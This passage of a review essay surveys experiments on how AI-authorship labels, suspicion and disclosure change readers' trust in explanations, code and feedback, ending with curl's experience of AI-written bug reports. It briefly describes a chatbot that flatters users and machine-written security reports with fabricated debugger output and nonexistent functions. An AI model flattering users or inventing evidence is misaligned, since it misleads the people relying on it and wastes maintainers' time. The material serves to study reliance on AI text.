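Only three of these experiments can measure readers' ability to tell right from wrong text separately from their overall willingness to believe it, and their results differed. Compared with no label, an AI label made American readers slightly less willing to believe headlines overall, made Chinese readers much worse at telling right from wrong in science posts, and had no clear effect on American readers of comments. None of the three found that the label made readers better at telling right from wrong.

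The studies disagree partly because they use different comparison groups. Gallegos and colleagues argue that unlabelled text is the better baseline for judging a labelling law, because most proposals would leave human writing unlabelled. For a vendor deciding whether to publish a model's guide under an engineer's name or an AI label, the relevant comparison is with text under a human name. Nahar and colleagues' results suggest that the human name may then do more harm than the AI label does good.

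It isn't clear what readers assume when they see no label. Altay and Gilardi infer that people expect unlabelled headlines to come from a person. But Nahar and colleagues' unlabelled group was less lenient on flawed comments than the group that saw the human label, which suggests that its members didn't just assume a human author. Perhaps being told that a person wrote something reassures readers in a way that assuming it does not.

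The labels also varied. Gallegos and colleagues credited their arguments to an "expert" AI model, which may have offset some of the distrust that a plain label causes. The Chinese notice was a warning in red. Readers of the basic-income article learned of ChatGPT's role only at the end. Altay and Gilardi doubt that small changes of wording matter much, because quite different labels have produced penalties of similar size on headlines. But in their second experiment, it did matter what readers understood the label to mean.

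A stronger warning may change what people think of an AI system without changing how much its advice influences them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three notices on a chatbot that tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. A notice that only identified the chatbot as AI changed none of the measured opinions of it. Notices that described its flattery lowered trust in its performance by about a tenth of a standard deviation but had little effect on how far people went along with its advice.

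Much of this research finds that same gap between what readers think of a text and how much it influences them. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, readers rated the article as less accurate but supported the policy no less. One reason may be that readers can weigh an argument regardless of who made it. Another may be that the label has a real effect on belief that is too small to measure. For example, if a label leads people to discount a message by 4%, and the message would otherwise move opinion by 10 points, the label removes 0.4 points, which is far too little for any of these experiments to detect.

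AI labels sometimes weaken persuasion. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes experiments by Ji and Zhang with texts that corrected false health claims. Labeling the texts as AI-written made them less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for part of the loss. The review also describes a study of 554 people by Ballot and colleagues, in which talking to a language model weakened belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories, and did so more when people thought they were talking to a human. In both cases the aim was to correct false beliefs, so any loss of persuasion left people wrong more often.

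Topic probably matters too, but the evidence is thin because almost every experiment that changed the topic also changed the label, the outcome and the country. Within a single topic, the text can affect belief more than the label does. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* reports that people found advice from a nurse more credible than the same kind of advice from AI, but that whether the advice fitted their expectations mattered more. Surprising advice lost credibility whatever its source. Some surprising advice is right, so readers who rely on intuition will make errors that no label corrects.

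None of these experiments recorded whether people acted on a labelled text. The closest measure is the link that Reis and colleagues offered, which was for the service rather than the advice. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a broader analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators were equally good at changing people's perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but AI was less good at changing what people said they intended to do. If labels work the same way, the drop that Reis and colleagues found in willingness to follow advice would overstate the drop in how many people actually follow it. This is only weak evidence about labelled text, because the experiments Huang and Wang analysed also covered newscasts and live chats.

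The closest thing to a pooled estimate of labels' effects is a 2026 meta-analysis by the International Panel on the Information Environment, which combined 60 results from 24 publications, with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, the analysis found that labels modestly lowered the credibility of content on average, but effects varied widely between formats, label designs and settings. It covered images and video as well as text, and it dealt with AI-generated misinformation, so its average doesn't measure whether labels also make readers doubt accurate text.

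## What suspicion and later discovery do to reliance

Many readers have no settled belief about who wrote a text. Either nobody has told them, or somebody has and they doubt it. Such a reader has something like a probability in mind, and the figures invented for Petra show what a sensible person would do with it. Suppose that engineers' setup guides are wrong 5% of the time and a model's are wrong 15% of the time. If *s* is the chance that a model wrote the guide, then

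chance of an error = 5% + (10% × *s*)

In Petra's case, checking was worthwhile once the chance of an error exceeded about 8%, which happens when *s* exceeds one third. A reader who cannot check the guide but can ask a colleague should drop it only when that chance exceeds about 13%, which happens when *s* exceeds five sixths. With these numbers, moderate suspicion justifies checking a guide but not discarding it.

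Few readers can be sure enough that a guide is machine-written to justify discarding it. If half of all guides were machine-written, and readers were as accurate as Joos and colleagues' LinkedIn readers, 66% of the guides they suspected would be machine-written, so they should check those guides and keep using them. If only a tenth of all guides were machine-written, the figure would be 18%, which is too low to make even a check worthwhile.

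Researchers have a harder time studying what real readers do when they are unsure who wrote an explanation, because suspicion cannot easily be assigned at random the way labels can.

### Learners who doubted the teaching assistant

Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, told some learners that a human had written their AI-generated feedback, and many of those learners saw through the claim. The 148 participants, all beginners or near-beginners, took an online tutorial in making pictures with computer code. After each of four modules, they submitted their code and received comments on its technique and design. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the comments, using the same prompt and tailoring them to each learner's code. One group received the comments after 5 seconds and another after 60 seconds, both with an AI label. A third group received them after 60 seconds and was told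 that a human teaching assistant had written them.

People usually wait longer for a person than for a machine, so a study without a group that waited for comments they knew were AI-written could not separate the effect of waiting from the effect of the author. In this study, among learners who knew that AI had written their comments, those who waited a minute wrote programs that were 0.55 standard deviations more complex than those of learners who got their comments almost at once. Perhaps the pause gave them time to think.

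After the tutorial, 23 of the 50 learners in the third group (46%) said they didn't believe a teaching assistant had written the comments. The table compares these 23 and the other 27 separately with the learners who waited just as long for comments labelled as AI. Differences are in standard deviations.

| | Believed or unsure (27) | Disbelieved (23) |
|---|---|---|
| Time on task | 0.61 higher | 0.70 lower |
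| Time with the tutorial window active | 0.56 higher | 0.68 lower |
| Length of program | 0.33 higher | 0.82 lower |
| Complexity of program | 0.22 higher | 0.77 lower |

Believers spent 948 seconds on each module, compared with 741 for the AI group. This difference narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.013) at the 0.01 threshold that Morris and Maes had set in advance because they were testing five outcomes. The differences in the length and complexity of believers' programs could easily be due to chance. The deficits among disbelievers are larger, but they come from an exploratory analysis. Disbelievers were also more likely to say they had skimmed the comments (26%, compared with 7 to 10% in the other groups), but that is only six of 23 people.

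However, Morris and Maes randomly assigned only who heard about a teaching assistant, not who believed it. If times varied about as much in each group, the disbelievers averaged roughly 510 seconds per module, and all 50 learners who heard about the assistant averaged about 750, almost the same as the AI group's 741.

Two explanations fit this result. Belief may have encouraged some learners while disbelief discouraged others, by amounts that happened to cancel out. Or the claim about an assistant may have had no effect, and the keener learners were more willing both to believe it and to work. Believers and disbelievers had similar coding experience, use of AI, opinions of AI and of teaching assistants, age and sex, but none of these measures patience or enthusiasm. Learners also reported their belief only after finishing, so someone who had enjoyed the tutorial may have been more inclined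 to believe its claims.

Morris and Maes prefer the first explanation. They suggest that a claim which seems dishonest reduces people's interest in the task. Disbelievers reported less interest than believers (3.83 against 4.52 out of 5) but felt just as watched and judged. But the keenness explanation would also account for these answers. Researchers could test the two explanations by making the assistant more convincing for a randomly chosen group of learners and checking whether that group works harder. Whichever explanation is right, falsely presenting the source as human had no average benefit over honestly labelling it as AI.

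The study measured effort more than reliance. Someone can write a complex program without following the comments, and Morris and Maes did not vary whether the comments were correct. Skimming comes closest to disuse, since someone who skims a valid correction is likely to miss it.

### Real and believed authors compared

In *AI, Expert or Peer?*, Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues (2025) gave 273 trainee teachers at a German university written comments without saying who wrote them. Each trainee saw a learning goal with three mistakes in it, meant for a lesson on Pythagoras' theorem, and one of 30 comments on that goal. Ten of the comments came from education experts, ten from fellow students and ten from ChatGPT. Participants guessed the author, rated the comment and then rewrote the goal. They recognised ChatGPT's comments 36% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

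These are their average ratings of usefulness, from 1 to 10, grouped first by who had written the comment and then by who participants thought had written it:

| Author | By real author | By believed author |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7.52 | 5.87 |
| Expert | 7.24 | 7.91 |
| Fellow student | 5.98 | 7.00 |

Participants rated ChatGPT's comments highest, but gave their lowest ratings to the comments they attributed to ChatGPT. Among the 85 people who read comments by ChatGPT, those who thought a fellow student had written the comment rated it 1.22 points more useful than those who recognised a machine, after adjustment for the comment's quality. Crediting an expert raised ratings by a similar amount, so participants seem to have cared more about whether the author was human than about the author's expertise.

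Finding a comment useless may also lead a reader to conclude that a machine wrote it. That probably doesn't fully explain the link between suspicion and low ratings. Jacobsen and colleagues describe an experiment by Mertens and colleagues in which teachers rated machine-written comments less useful when the comments were randomly labeled as AI-written.

Participants' beliefs about who wrote a comment went with large differences in their ratings but had no detectable connection with how many suggestions they adopted. They adopted 52% of ChatGPT's suggestions, 45% of the experts' and 42% of the students'. Only the comment's quality, as scored by trained raters, clearly predicted how many suggestions a participant adopted. The real author, participants' own ratings and whether they had guessed the author correctly did not. The suggestions pointed out real mistakes, so participants who didn't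 adopt them either discarded good advice or tried to follow it and failed.

This is only limited reassurance about suspicion. Participants were told to implement the suggestions rather than their own ideas, so they had little choice that suspicion might affect. The analysis also included only 160 people.

In the coding tutorial, by contrast, believers worked longer than the AI group but did not rate the comments significantly more helpful. The trainee teachers' beliefs were associated with their ratings but not with their revisions. This may be because the coding learners could stop whenever they liked, while the trainee teachers had one short task and were told to follow the advice. If so, suspicion would matter most when readers are free to stop, as with most documentation. The direction of the effect may also vary. Jacobsen and colleagues mention a study by Kao and Reynolds in which language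 students wrote better when they believed their feedback came from an automated system than when they assumed it came from a teacher.

Readers who know the subject can still be unsure who wrote a text. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) recruited 69 people with a background in machine learning to judge abstracts of research papers in that field from before ChatGPT. Each abstract had three versions, which were the human-written original, a version edited by the small model Llama 3.1 8B, and one that the same model wrote from the full paper. About half of the readers were told which version they had, and the others had to guess.

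The 33 guessers were right about 35 of 98 abstracts, no better than chance. They recognised only 3 of the 33 wholly machine-written abstracts and thought 20 of the 33 were a person's unaided work. The table shows average trust on a scale from −2 to 2. The first two columns group the abstracts by their real author, and the third groups the guessers' abstracts by who they thought had written them.

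| Author | Real author, readers told | Real author, readers guessing | Believed author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Person, edited by the model | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Model | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Among readers who guessed the author, neither the real nor the believed author made a clear difference to trust. Akpinar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that readers preferred abstracts they believed a person had written, because readers rated those as clear, comprehensive, engaging and concise. The evidence for this is weak, because the significance tests compare each average with the neutral point of the scale, not with one another. Readers also rated the abstracts they thought were machine-written slightly clearer (0.59 against 0.53), but they attributed only ten abstracts to a machine.

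The researchers randomly assigned readers either to be told who wrote an abstract or to guess. Readers who knew that a person had written an abstract gave it about twice as much trust as readers who had to guess, though this estimate is rough because each group had only about 35 people. The readers' written comments suggest a reason for the difference. Guessers looked for signs of a machine, while readers who knew the author looked for results and numbers. One guesser took an abstract's lack of results as a sign of AI, but a person had written it.

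So wondering who wrote a text may distract readers from checking whether it is right. Suspicion would then make readers worse at telling right texts from wrong ones, as well as stricter. The experiment couldn't test this, because it didn't score the abstracts as right or wrong. The researchers also told the guessers to think about authorship, which most readers do only if something prompts them.

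### The replicant effect

Readers' trust in a suspected text may also depend on the texts around it. Jakesch and colleagues (2019) found that people who thought they were seeing only machine-written Airbnb profiles trusted the hosts about as much as people who thought they were seeing only human-written ones. When people thought the set was mixed, they trusted a host less if they believed AI had written the profile. Jakesch and colleagues called this the replicant effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

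This makes some sense for judging a host. If every host uses a model, readers learn nothing about any one host from its use. If only some do, a host's use of a model may suggest that it took less trouble than the others. The reasoning doesn't apply to whether a setup guide is correct. A model that gets 15% of its guides wrong has the same error rate whether engineers or the same model wrote the other guides on the site. Readers have a reason to choose a human-written guide if there is one, but its presence doesn't make the model's guide less accurate.

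Shekar and colleagues and Nahar and colleagues each told a participant the same thing about every text, so no participant saw a mixture. Because of the replicant effect, their AI labels may have lowered trust less than the same labels would on a website where only some pages carry them. In Akpinar and colleagues' experiment, the readers who knew who wrote each abstract did see a mixture, and they trusted the wholly machine-written abstracts least. The replicant effect predicts this result, but it could also have arisen because the small model wrote weaker abstracts.

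When human-written and AI-written explanations are mixed without labels, readers distrust the ones they suspect are AI-written. If AI-written explanations are fairly rare in the set, people wrote most of the ones readers suspect.

### Finding out afterwards

A reader who learns later who wrote a text has already judged it and perhaps acted on it. Suppose Petra had followed a correct guide, restarted the server successfully and then learned that a model had written the steps. She would learn almost nothing about those steps from this, because she had already tested them. Knowing the author would still matter for settings whose effects haven't appeared yet, and for the next guide under the same engineer's name.

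People can revise their opinion of text they have already read. Morris and Maes describe an experiment by Nazaretsky and colleagues (2024) in which students rated the same feedback less favourably after learning that AI had generated it. A difference in writing therefore cannot explain the drop. But the study measured what students thought of the feedback, so it does not show whether they would have used it any less.

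Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, studied how the drop depends on the kind of text and on how much of it AI supposedly wrote. Their 261 participants in Japan each read four texts from a set that ranged from a letter of thanks to a tutorial on operating new equipment, all written by GPT-4o. They rated the supposed author of each text, then rated the author again after they were told that AI had generated or edited some percentage of the text, from 0 to 100, with those sentences highlighted.

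Participants rated authors as less trustworthy, competent and likable as the stated AI share increased. Authors of personal letters and emails lost more trust than authors of descriptive texts such as the tutorial. Participants who considered themselves better at using or detecting AI tended to be more forgiving.

Participants also explained their ratings, and 144 of their 929 comments said that the author now seemed less credible or expert. More than half of these 144 were about descriptive or analytical texts. One participant, told that AI had produced 80% of a descriptive text, said that nobody could tell whether the author had verified the information. But the most common kind of comment (183) was that the author had used AI appropriately or that learning about it changed nothing.

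The experiment may exaggerate the effect. Participants answered the same questions before and after the revelation and were asked to explain any change, which strongly hinted that their ratings should change. The ratings also concerned the author, and people can think less of an author without thinking less of the text. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study by Rae in which readers considered creators who used AI less qualified and thought they had made less effort, but trusted the quality of the writing just as much.

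Schilke and Reimann also studied trust in the author. Across 13 experiments, as Akpinar and colleagues report, people had less trust in individuals and organisations that disclosed using AI. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to a loss of legitimacy, meaning that using AI seemed to depart from what people expect of someone in that role. People with a favourable view of AI reacted less strongly.

Schilke and Reimann also found that trust suffers more when a third party exposes an author's use of AI than when the author admits it. This may be because an author who is exposed also appears to have hidden it. According to work cited by Morris and Maes, people take a bad outcome harder when they blame it on deliberate betrayal than when they blame chance or incompetence.

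This gives authors an incentive to hide their use of AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that admitting it lowers readers' trust in an author by 10 points and being exposed lowers it by 25. Staying silent then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 40%. Most readers cannot recognise machine prose, so many authors will expect to go undetected. When one is exposed, readers who lose trust in the author may also stop using that author's sound guides, which is disuse.

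### Students who knew that AI might be involved

In one university course, the possibility that AI had helped write feedback did no visible harm to students' trust in it. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports a semester-long experiment with 11 teaching assistants and 88 machine learning students. After a teaching assistant had graded an answer, software randomly determined whether to offer a draft comment by OpenAI's o4-mini, which the assistant could send, edit or ignore. Students rated the usefulness of 468 comments. The average rating was 3.48 out of 5 when the assistant had seen a draft and 3.47 when there was none. In interviews, students generally said they couldn't tell which comments had involved AI, and they did not volunteer that they trusted the feedback less.

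These results conflict less with the other studies than they seem to. All the students had agreed in advance to receive comments that might be AI-assisted, so any general suspicion this created applied equally to both kinds of comment. Comparing the ratings therefore shows the effect of the real source, but not of suspicion. The difference in source was also diluted, because assistants who saw a draft used it in only about 54% of the comments they then wrote. The evidence on trust comes only from what nine volunteers did not mention when interviewed.

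Human review may also have helped maintain trust. All nine students wanted a person to oversee the feedback and were hesitant about comments that came entirely from a model. The teaching assistants did read the model's drafts, and the wording of their final comments overlapped only moderately with those drafts, so students were largely right to trust them.

Suspicion could have harmed students in this course if they had been able to spot the AI-assisted comments and had ignored them, because those comments tended to be better. Three course experts compared 105 pairs of comments without knowing which had involved a draft. They preferred the comment from the AI-assisted condition in 65 pairs and the other comment in 4, usually because the preferred comment was more specific.

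### The case against Virginia Dignum

Public accusations of AI use can rest on evidence that has several possible explanations. In September 2026, Sweden's national board for research misconduct dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026). PCh24.pl's *Szwecja ma swoją Mróz-Gorgoń* (2026), a Polish news report from the month before, says the complaint alleged that six references in her book *The AI Paradox* led to sources that did not exist and that AI had generated some chapters.

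Dignum denied both claims. She told the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* that the references had gone wrong during conversion in LaTeX, a typesetting system, and that AI had not invented them. Her explanation can be checked, because a reference garbled by software should trace back to a real work in the original bibliography, while one invented by a model should not.

Dignum's account of the prose is harder to test. Her first language is Portuguese, and she said she had used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to polish her English. She estimated that this affected a few sentences in each chapter and at most 10% of the text, though she had not counted. Those passages could well show a model's habits even if every idea in them was hers, so a detector could correctly identify the polish without showing who had supplied the argument.

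Accusations based on style alone are weaker still, but they can have serious consequences. Akpinar and colleagues report that the University of Minnesota expelled a doctoral student accused of using a language model in an exam, after faculty judged that parts of his answers resembled ChatGPT's in style and structure. He said he had used AI only to check his grammar.

In another case, the Swedish board did find misconduct, in a Lund University doctoral thesis that contained 14 fabricated references, according to Lundagård's *AI use suspected in Lund University doctoral thesis*. The author denied using any AI tools and kept the doctorate.

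People may also hear of an accusation without hearing its outcome. Four weeks before news broke that the board had dismissed the accusation against Dignum, a PCh24.pl headline likened her to a Polish official caught up in a scandal over an error-filled report. Someone who saw only the headline might still avoid the book. Dismissing an accusation also doesn't correct a faulty reference. Six bad references are a good reason to look up the others before relying on them, and would be just as good a reason if the author had mistyped them all herself.

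## Software documentation, code comments and bug reports

Statements about software are unusually easy to test. A reader who doubts a help page about a command can run the command, whereas checking a medical answer requires a doctor. Yet people mostly read documentation to avoid this work. A programmer might read that a function returns an empty list when it finds nothing so that she can use the function without studying its forty lines of code, and the description saves her no work if she has to study them to check it.

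Programmers leave comments in code for human readers. The computer ignores them, so routine testing doesn't catch their mistakes. Wrong code often crashes or gives a wrong result, but a wrong comment can stay there indefinitely. One file in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, an experiment by Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), contains a function that converts Celsius to Kelvin by adding 273.15, but its comment reads "Convert a temperature in Celsius to Fahrenheit." A programmer who believed the comment would get 293 for a room at 20 degrees and would probably notice the mistake. If a comment gave a time limit in seconds when the code counted milliseconds, the mistake could stay hidden for much longer.

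A comment that disagrees with its code harms people who rely on it when they write other code. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, made this point in a talk that Brockmeier (2026) describes in *Open source security in spite of AI*. He said that AI tools are good at noticing these disagreements, a job that bores people.

Programmers also miss errors in explanations they could have tested. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, and found incorrect information in 52% of them. Participants in a small user study still preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 35% of the time, and they overlooked the incorrect information 39% of the time. Current models give incorrect information far less often.

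### Reviewing code with an AI label

Khojah and colleagues studied code review, in which a programmer checks a proposed change for problems before it becomes part of a shared program. They asked 32 practitioners from 20 software organisations, with an average of seven years' experience, to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. All the code came from two open-source projects and dated from before October 2021, so people had written it. The researchers added some faults and chose seven passages of 2 to 25 lines. Some participants saw a given passage as ordinary code, while others saw it labelled as the work of CodeForgeAI, a fictional tool.

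An eye tracker recorded how long participants' eyes rested on each passage and how far they jumped between rests. On very short passages, the label made no meaningful difference to viewing time. On a six-line passage that usually took about 15 seconds, the label added 5 seconds. On a more complex 25-line passage, it added 15 seconds, or 60%. The jumps stayed the same length, at around 85 to 110 pixels.

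Khojah and colleagues treat short eye jumps as a sign of detailed reading. Because jump length didn't change, they conclude that reviewers spent more time on labelled code without reading it more thoroughly, although many participants believed they had. But jump length is a debatable measure of care. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, an earlier eye-tracking study, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) expected short jumps from reviewers who distrusted the code and searched it inefficiently. If short jumps can come from either close reading or inefficient searching, the unchanged length doesn't settle how carefully people read.

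The experiment also can't show whether the label improved calibration, because the researchers didn't score whether participants found the faults. The extra seconds may have helped reviewers catch faults, led them to suspect sound lines, or done neither. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more faults. This is some evidence that the extra time helped, but a reviewer may also look longer at a fault because she has already noticed it.

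Besides naming an author, the label highlighted the passage and included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Of the 32 participants, 14 used that prompt in their reviews. Some treated it as an explanation of the code, while others went back and forth to check that the code did what the prompt asked. Highlighting a passage and attaching a written request might lengthen reading even if the label named a colleague. But the prompt can be useful. For the Kelvin function, it asks for a conversion from Celsius to Kelvin, so a reader who compared the prompt, comment and code could work out that the comment was wrong and the code was right.

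In interviews, 20 participants said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same standards. The other 12 said they had looked for different things depending on the label. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and looked for untidy code, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. One game developer said that a person who wrote strangely complex code probably had a reason, but that the same code from an AI would just look strange. So readers' beliefs about who wrote a text can change what they infer from something odd in it. Either inference can be wrong, since a person's odd code may be a mistake and an AI's may handle a case the reviewer hasn't thought of.

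### Looking at the tests instead

Bertram and colleagues had ten students each review six patches, which are small corrections to a program, for software that draws charts. For each student, the researchers randomly credited three patches to a human developer and three to jGenProg, an automatic repair tool that predates today's language models. Students accepted 60% of the patches labeled as the machine's and 52% of those labeled as the human's. They judged 65% of the machine-labeled patches correctly, compared with 60% of the human-labeled ones, and spent about the same time on each kind, just under six minutes per patch.

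With about 30 reviews under each label, the gap in acceptance has a margin of error of roughly 25 percentage points, so the study could have missed a large effect on acceptance or accuracy. Its main finding is that students spent more time on the corrected code under a human name, and more on the tests (short programs that check whether the code gives the expected results) under the machine label. This finding is also less secure than it looks, because the statistic printed for the overall shift in attention, F(1, 5) = 2.149, corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.2, although the paper reports it as below 0.05.

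Repair tools of that period often produced patches that passed the available tests without fixing the underlying fault. The shift, if it is real, could therefore help reviewers who studied the tests to see what they failed to cover, but mislead those who accepted a patch because it passed. A developer in Khojah and colleagues' study similarly expected language models to make logical mistakes that the tests would not catch. Reviewers in that study were given no tests, so they had only the code to look at, which may partly explain why the label lengthened viewing time in one study and not in the other.

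A human author's rank may have a similar effect to a machine label. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had 37 students review patches credited to either a senior developer paid $100 an hour or a junior one paid $40. Students divided their attention differently depending on the credited developer, but their performance did not differ significantly. The paper's method section opens by describing what seems to be another experiment, about GitHub Copilot, so the study's details call for some caution.

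These three experiments all varied the stated author of code. Applying their results to help pages and setup guides is an inference, and there are reasons to expect different results. Reviewers are supposed to look for faults and have the code in front of them, while someone reading a help page wants to finish a task and often can't see the code. An AI label that makes a reviewer look 15 seconds longer might make a help-page reader close the page, much as some beginners in Morris and Maes's coding tutorial seem to have skimmed their feedback.

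### Whether a comment is evidence

Programmers copy more of a model's code when it comes with comments. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) gave 173 people one of five programming puzzles to solve in JavaScript. After trying it alone, participants saw a solution by ChatGPT, with or without comments, and could use all, some or none of it. They knew the solution was AI-generated. The researchers measured how much of it they used by comparing their final code with ChatGPT's.

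Comments raised the combined similarity score by 0.34 (*p* = 0.027), which is about a third of a standard deviation if the score is scaled in the usual way. The effect was about the same at every level of expertise. (The paper gives the *p*-value for the whole model as 0.46, but the accompanying statistic implies about 0.046, so 0.46 looks like a misprint.) Participants' attitudes to AI did not predict how much code they adopted.

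The result gives little evidence about very experienced engineers, because half of the participants had programmed for three years or less. The code itself may also have differed between versions, since the researchers obtained them with separate prompts, one asking for meaningful comments and the other for no comments.

Every solution in the experiment was correct, so using more of the code could not be misuse. For participants whose own attempts had failed, the comments may have reduced disuse. The model added the comments because the researchers asked for them. They were not evidence that the code was correct, because the version without comments passed all the same checks.

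Code comments can be better evidence of careful work when a person wrote them than when a model did. As an invented example, suppose careful programmers comment 80% of their functions and careless ones 40%. Seeing a comment on a function then doubles the odds that its author was careful. A model that comments everything on request does so whether its code is good or bad, so its comments don't change the odds that the code is good. A reader who interprets them as they would a person's comments will be reassured without having any evidence for it.

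Comments can still help readers understand the code and so judge it better. Li and colleagues describe a study by Kolodziej in which people understood code with comments faster and more accurately, and one by Börstler and Paech in which even poor comments made code seem more readable. So comments probably both improve understanding and reassure readers. Researchers could separate these effects by repeating the JavaScript experiment with some faulty solutions. Programmers should adopt less of the faulty code when it has comments if the comments mainly improve understanding, and more if they mainly reassure readers.

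Comparing a comment with its code works best when the two have different origins. If a model misunderstands a request and writes both, they may agree and both be wrong. Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies for *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*. One developer raised the same problem about using AI both to write code and to review it: "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it". The prompt in Khojah and colleagues' label avoids this problem, since a person supposedly wrote it before the code existed.

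### Bad bug reports at curl

Bug reports explain code to the people who know it best. The curl project, whose software runs in phones, cars and televisions, began paying rewards for reports of security flaws in 2019. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) says that by July 2025 the project had paid over $90,000 for reports of 81 genuine flaws. About 20% of submissions so far that year were "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-written reports, and only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities.

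Three or four members of a seven-person team worked on each report, perhaps for half an hour each and sometimes for as long as three hours. At the low end, that is an hour and a half of work per report, or 30 hours for each real flaw if one report in 20 is genuine. At the earlier rate, which Stenberg put at about one in six, it would have been nine hours per flaw.

One report from May 2025, on an attack using the HTTP/3 protocol, shows that a text can include fake versions of the evidence a careful reader looks for. It contained made-up output from a debugger, a tool for watching a program run, and the function it named as the cause did not exist in curl. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it.

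If the team had rejected everything that looked machine-written, most of the remaining submissions would still have been wrong. Of every 100 submissions in early 2025, about 20 were recognisable slop and 5 were valid. The other 75 or so were also wrong, but the team couldn't tell whether a machine had written them. Removing the slop would have raised the valid share only from 5% to about 6%. In slides for a later talk, Stenberg put the share of slop at 30 to 70% and said the exact rate was hard to assess.

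The team first based its response on whether AI had written a report. It required reporters to declare any use of AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them in public helped somewhat. At the start of 2026, the team stopped paying rewards altogether.

These measures carried some risk of disuse. Rejecting fabricated reports was sound, but ending the rewards also removed an incentive for skilled researchers, as Stenberg had acknowledged it would. Later, the team stopped accepting security reports for all of July 2026 to give its members a rest, according to the Russian news report *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). Researchers had to hold even correct findings until August.

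### Good bug reports from machines

The same maintainers welcomed bugs found with AI while the slop was at its worst. In autumn 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent them a long list of possible problems from his AI-assisted tools. Stenberg called them "truly awesome findings" in a post that Willison quotes in *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*. Stenberg (2025) reports in *A new breed of analyzers* that the team merged about 50 fixes from the first list and set aside the false alarms and trivia. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) reports that by May 2026 AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities.

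Reports from the public then also improved. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote in April that almost every report now involved AI and that 15 to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a rate as before the slop. When someone asked what curl had changed, he answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The improvement came soon after the rewards ended, which could also have discouraged careless reporters. But maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend, so better tools are probably the main cause.

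Many people have not updated their beliefs. In October 2026, Stenberg (2026) complained in *ignore the slop* that people still advised him to ignore AI reports and still thought most were made up, although slop had practically disappeared since the spring. Like Owen, they identify the author correctly but overestimate how often it is wrong. Following their advice would now be disuse on a large scale. Every one of the hundreds of reports that curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent, so ignoring AI reports would have meant ignoring all of them, including those that described real vulnerabilities.

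The team's newer rules limit its workload and no longer depend on who wrote the text. Since 26 October 2026, it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, attributes this change entirely to the number of reports, and accepts that it gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws. Each contributor may also have only two proposed code changes open at once, whether or not they use AI. In *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, Stenberg (2026), Stenberg complains that many contributors paste in a model's long explanation. He suspects that some do so because they don't understand the change themselves, in which case a contributor's name is poor evidence that anyone can answer questions about the code.

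A batch of 45 reports from November 2026 shows why maintainers can't simply accept or reject such a text as a whole. They came from OSS-Scanner, a service by the AI company Anthropic that searches open-source code for security flaws, and all 45 claimed to describe vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
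| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner found something that needed fixing in 41 cases (91%), but it correctly identified a vulnerability in only 11%. The team had recently become stricter about what counts as a minor vulnerability, which explains some of the gap. A maintainer who discarded every report with an exaggerated claim would have missed 36 real bugs. But trusting every report because most were sound would have made curl less safe, because the completely wrong report proposed a fix that would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

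Even a mistaken report can be useful. *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, Stenberg (2026) notes that several recent AI-assisted reports resulted from unclear documentation, which could mislead human programmers in the same way.

Maintainers now have less need to trust the reporter, mainly because reports often come with a good reproducer, a small program that triggers the problem. A maintainer can run a reproducer and watch what happens, whereas the debugger output in the HTTP/3 report was text they could only believe or disbelieve. Someone who knows how people use curl still has to judge whether the problem matters, because many of the new reports depend on combinations of options that no real application is likely to use.

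## What in the text itself wins acceptance

A software maintainer can check a bug report by running code that reproduces the bug, but most readers have only the text to go on. Participants in the experiments below knew that AI wrote the answers and still accepted many wrong ones, so a belief that a person wrote them cannot explain their trust. They were responding to the text, including its length, confident wording, citations and reasoning.

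### Length and confident wording

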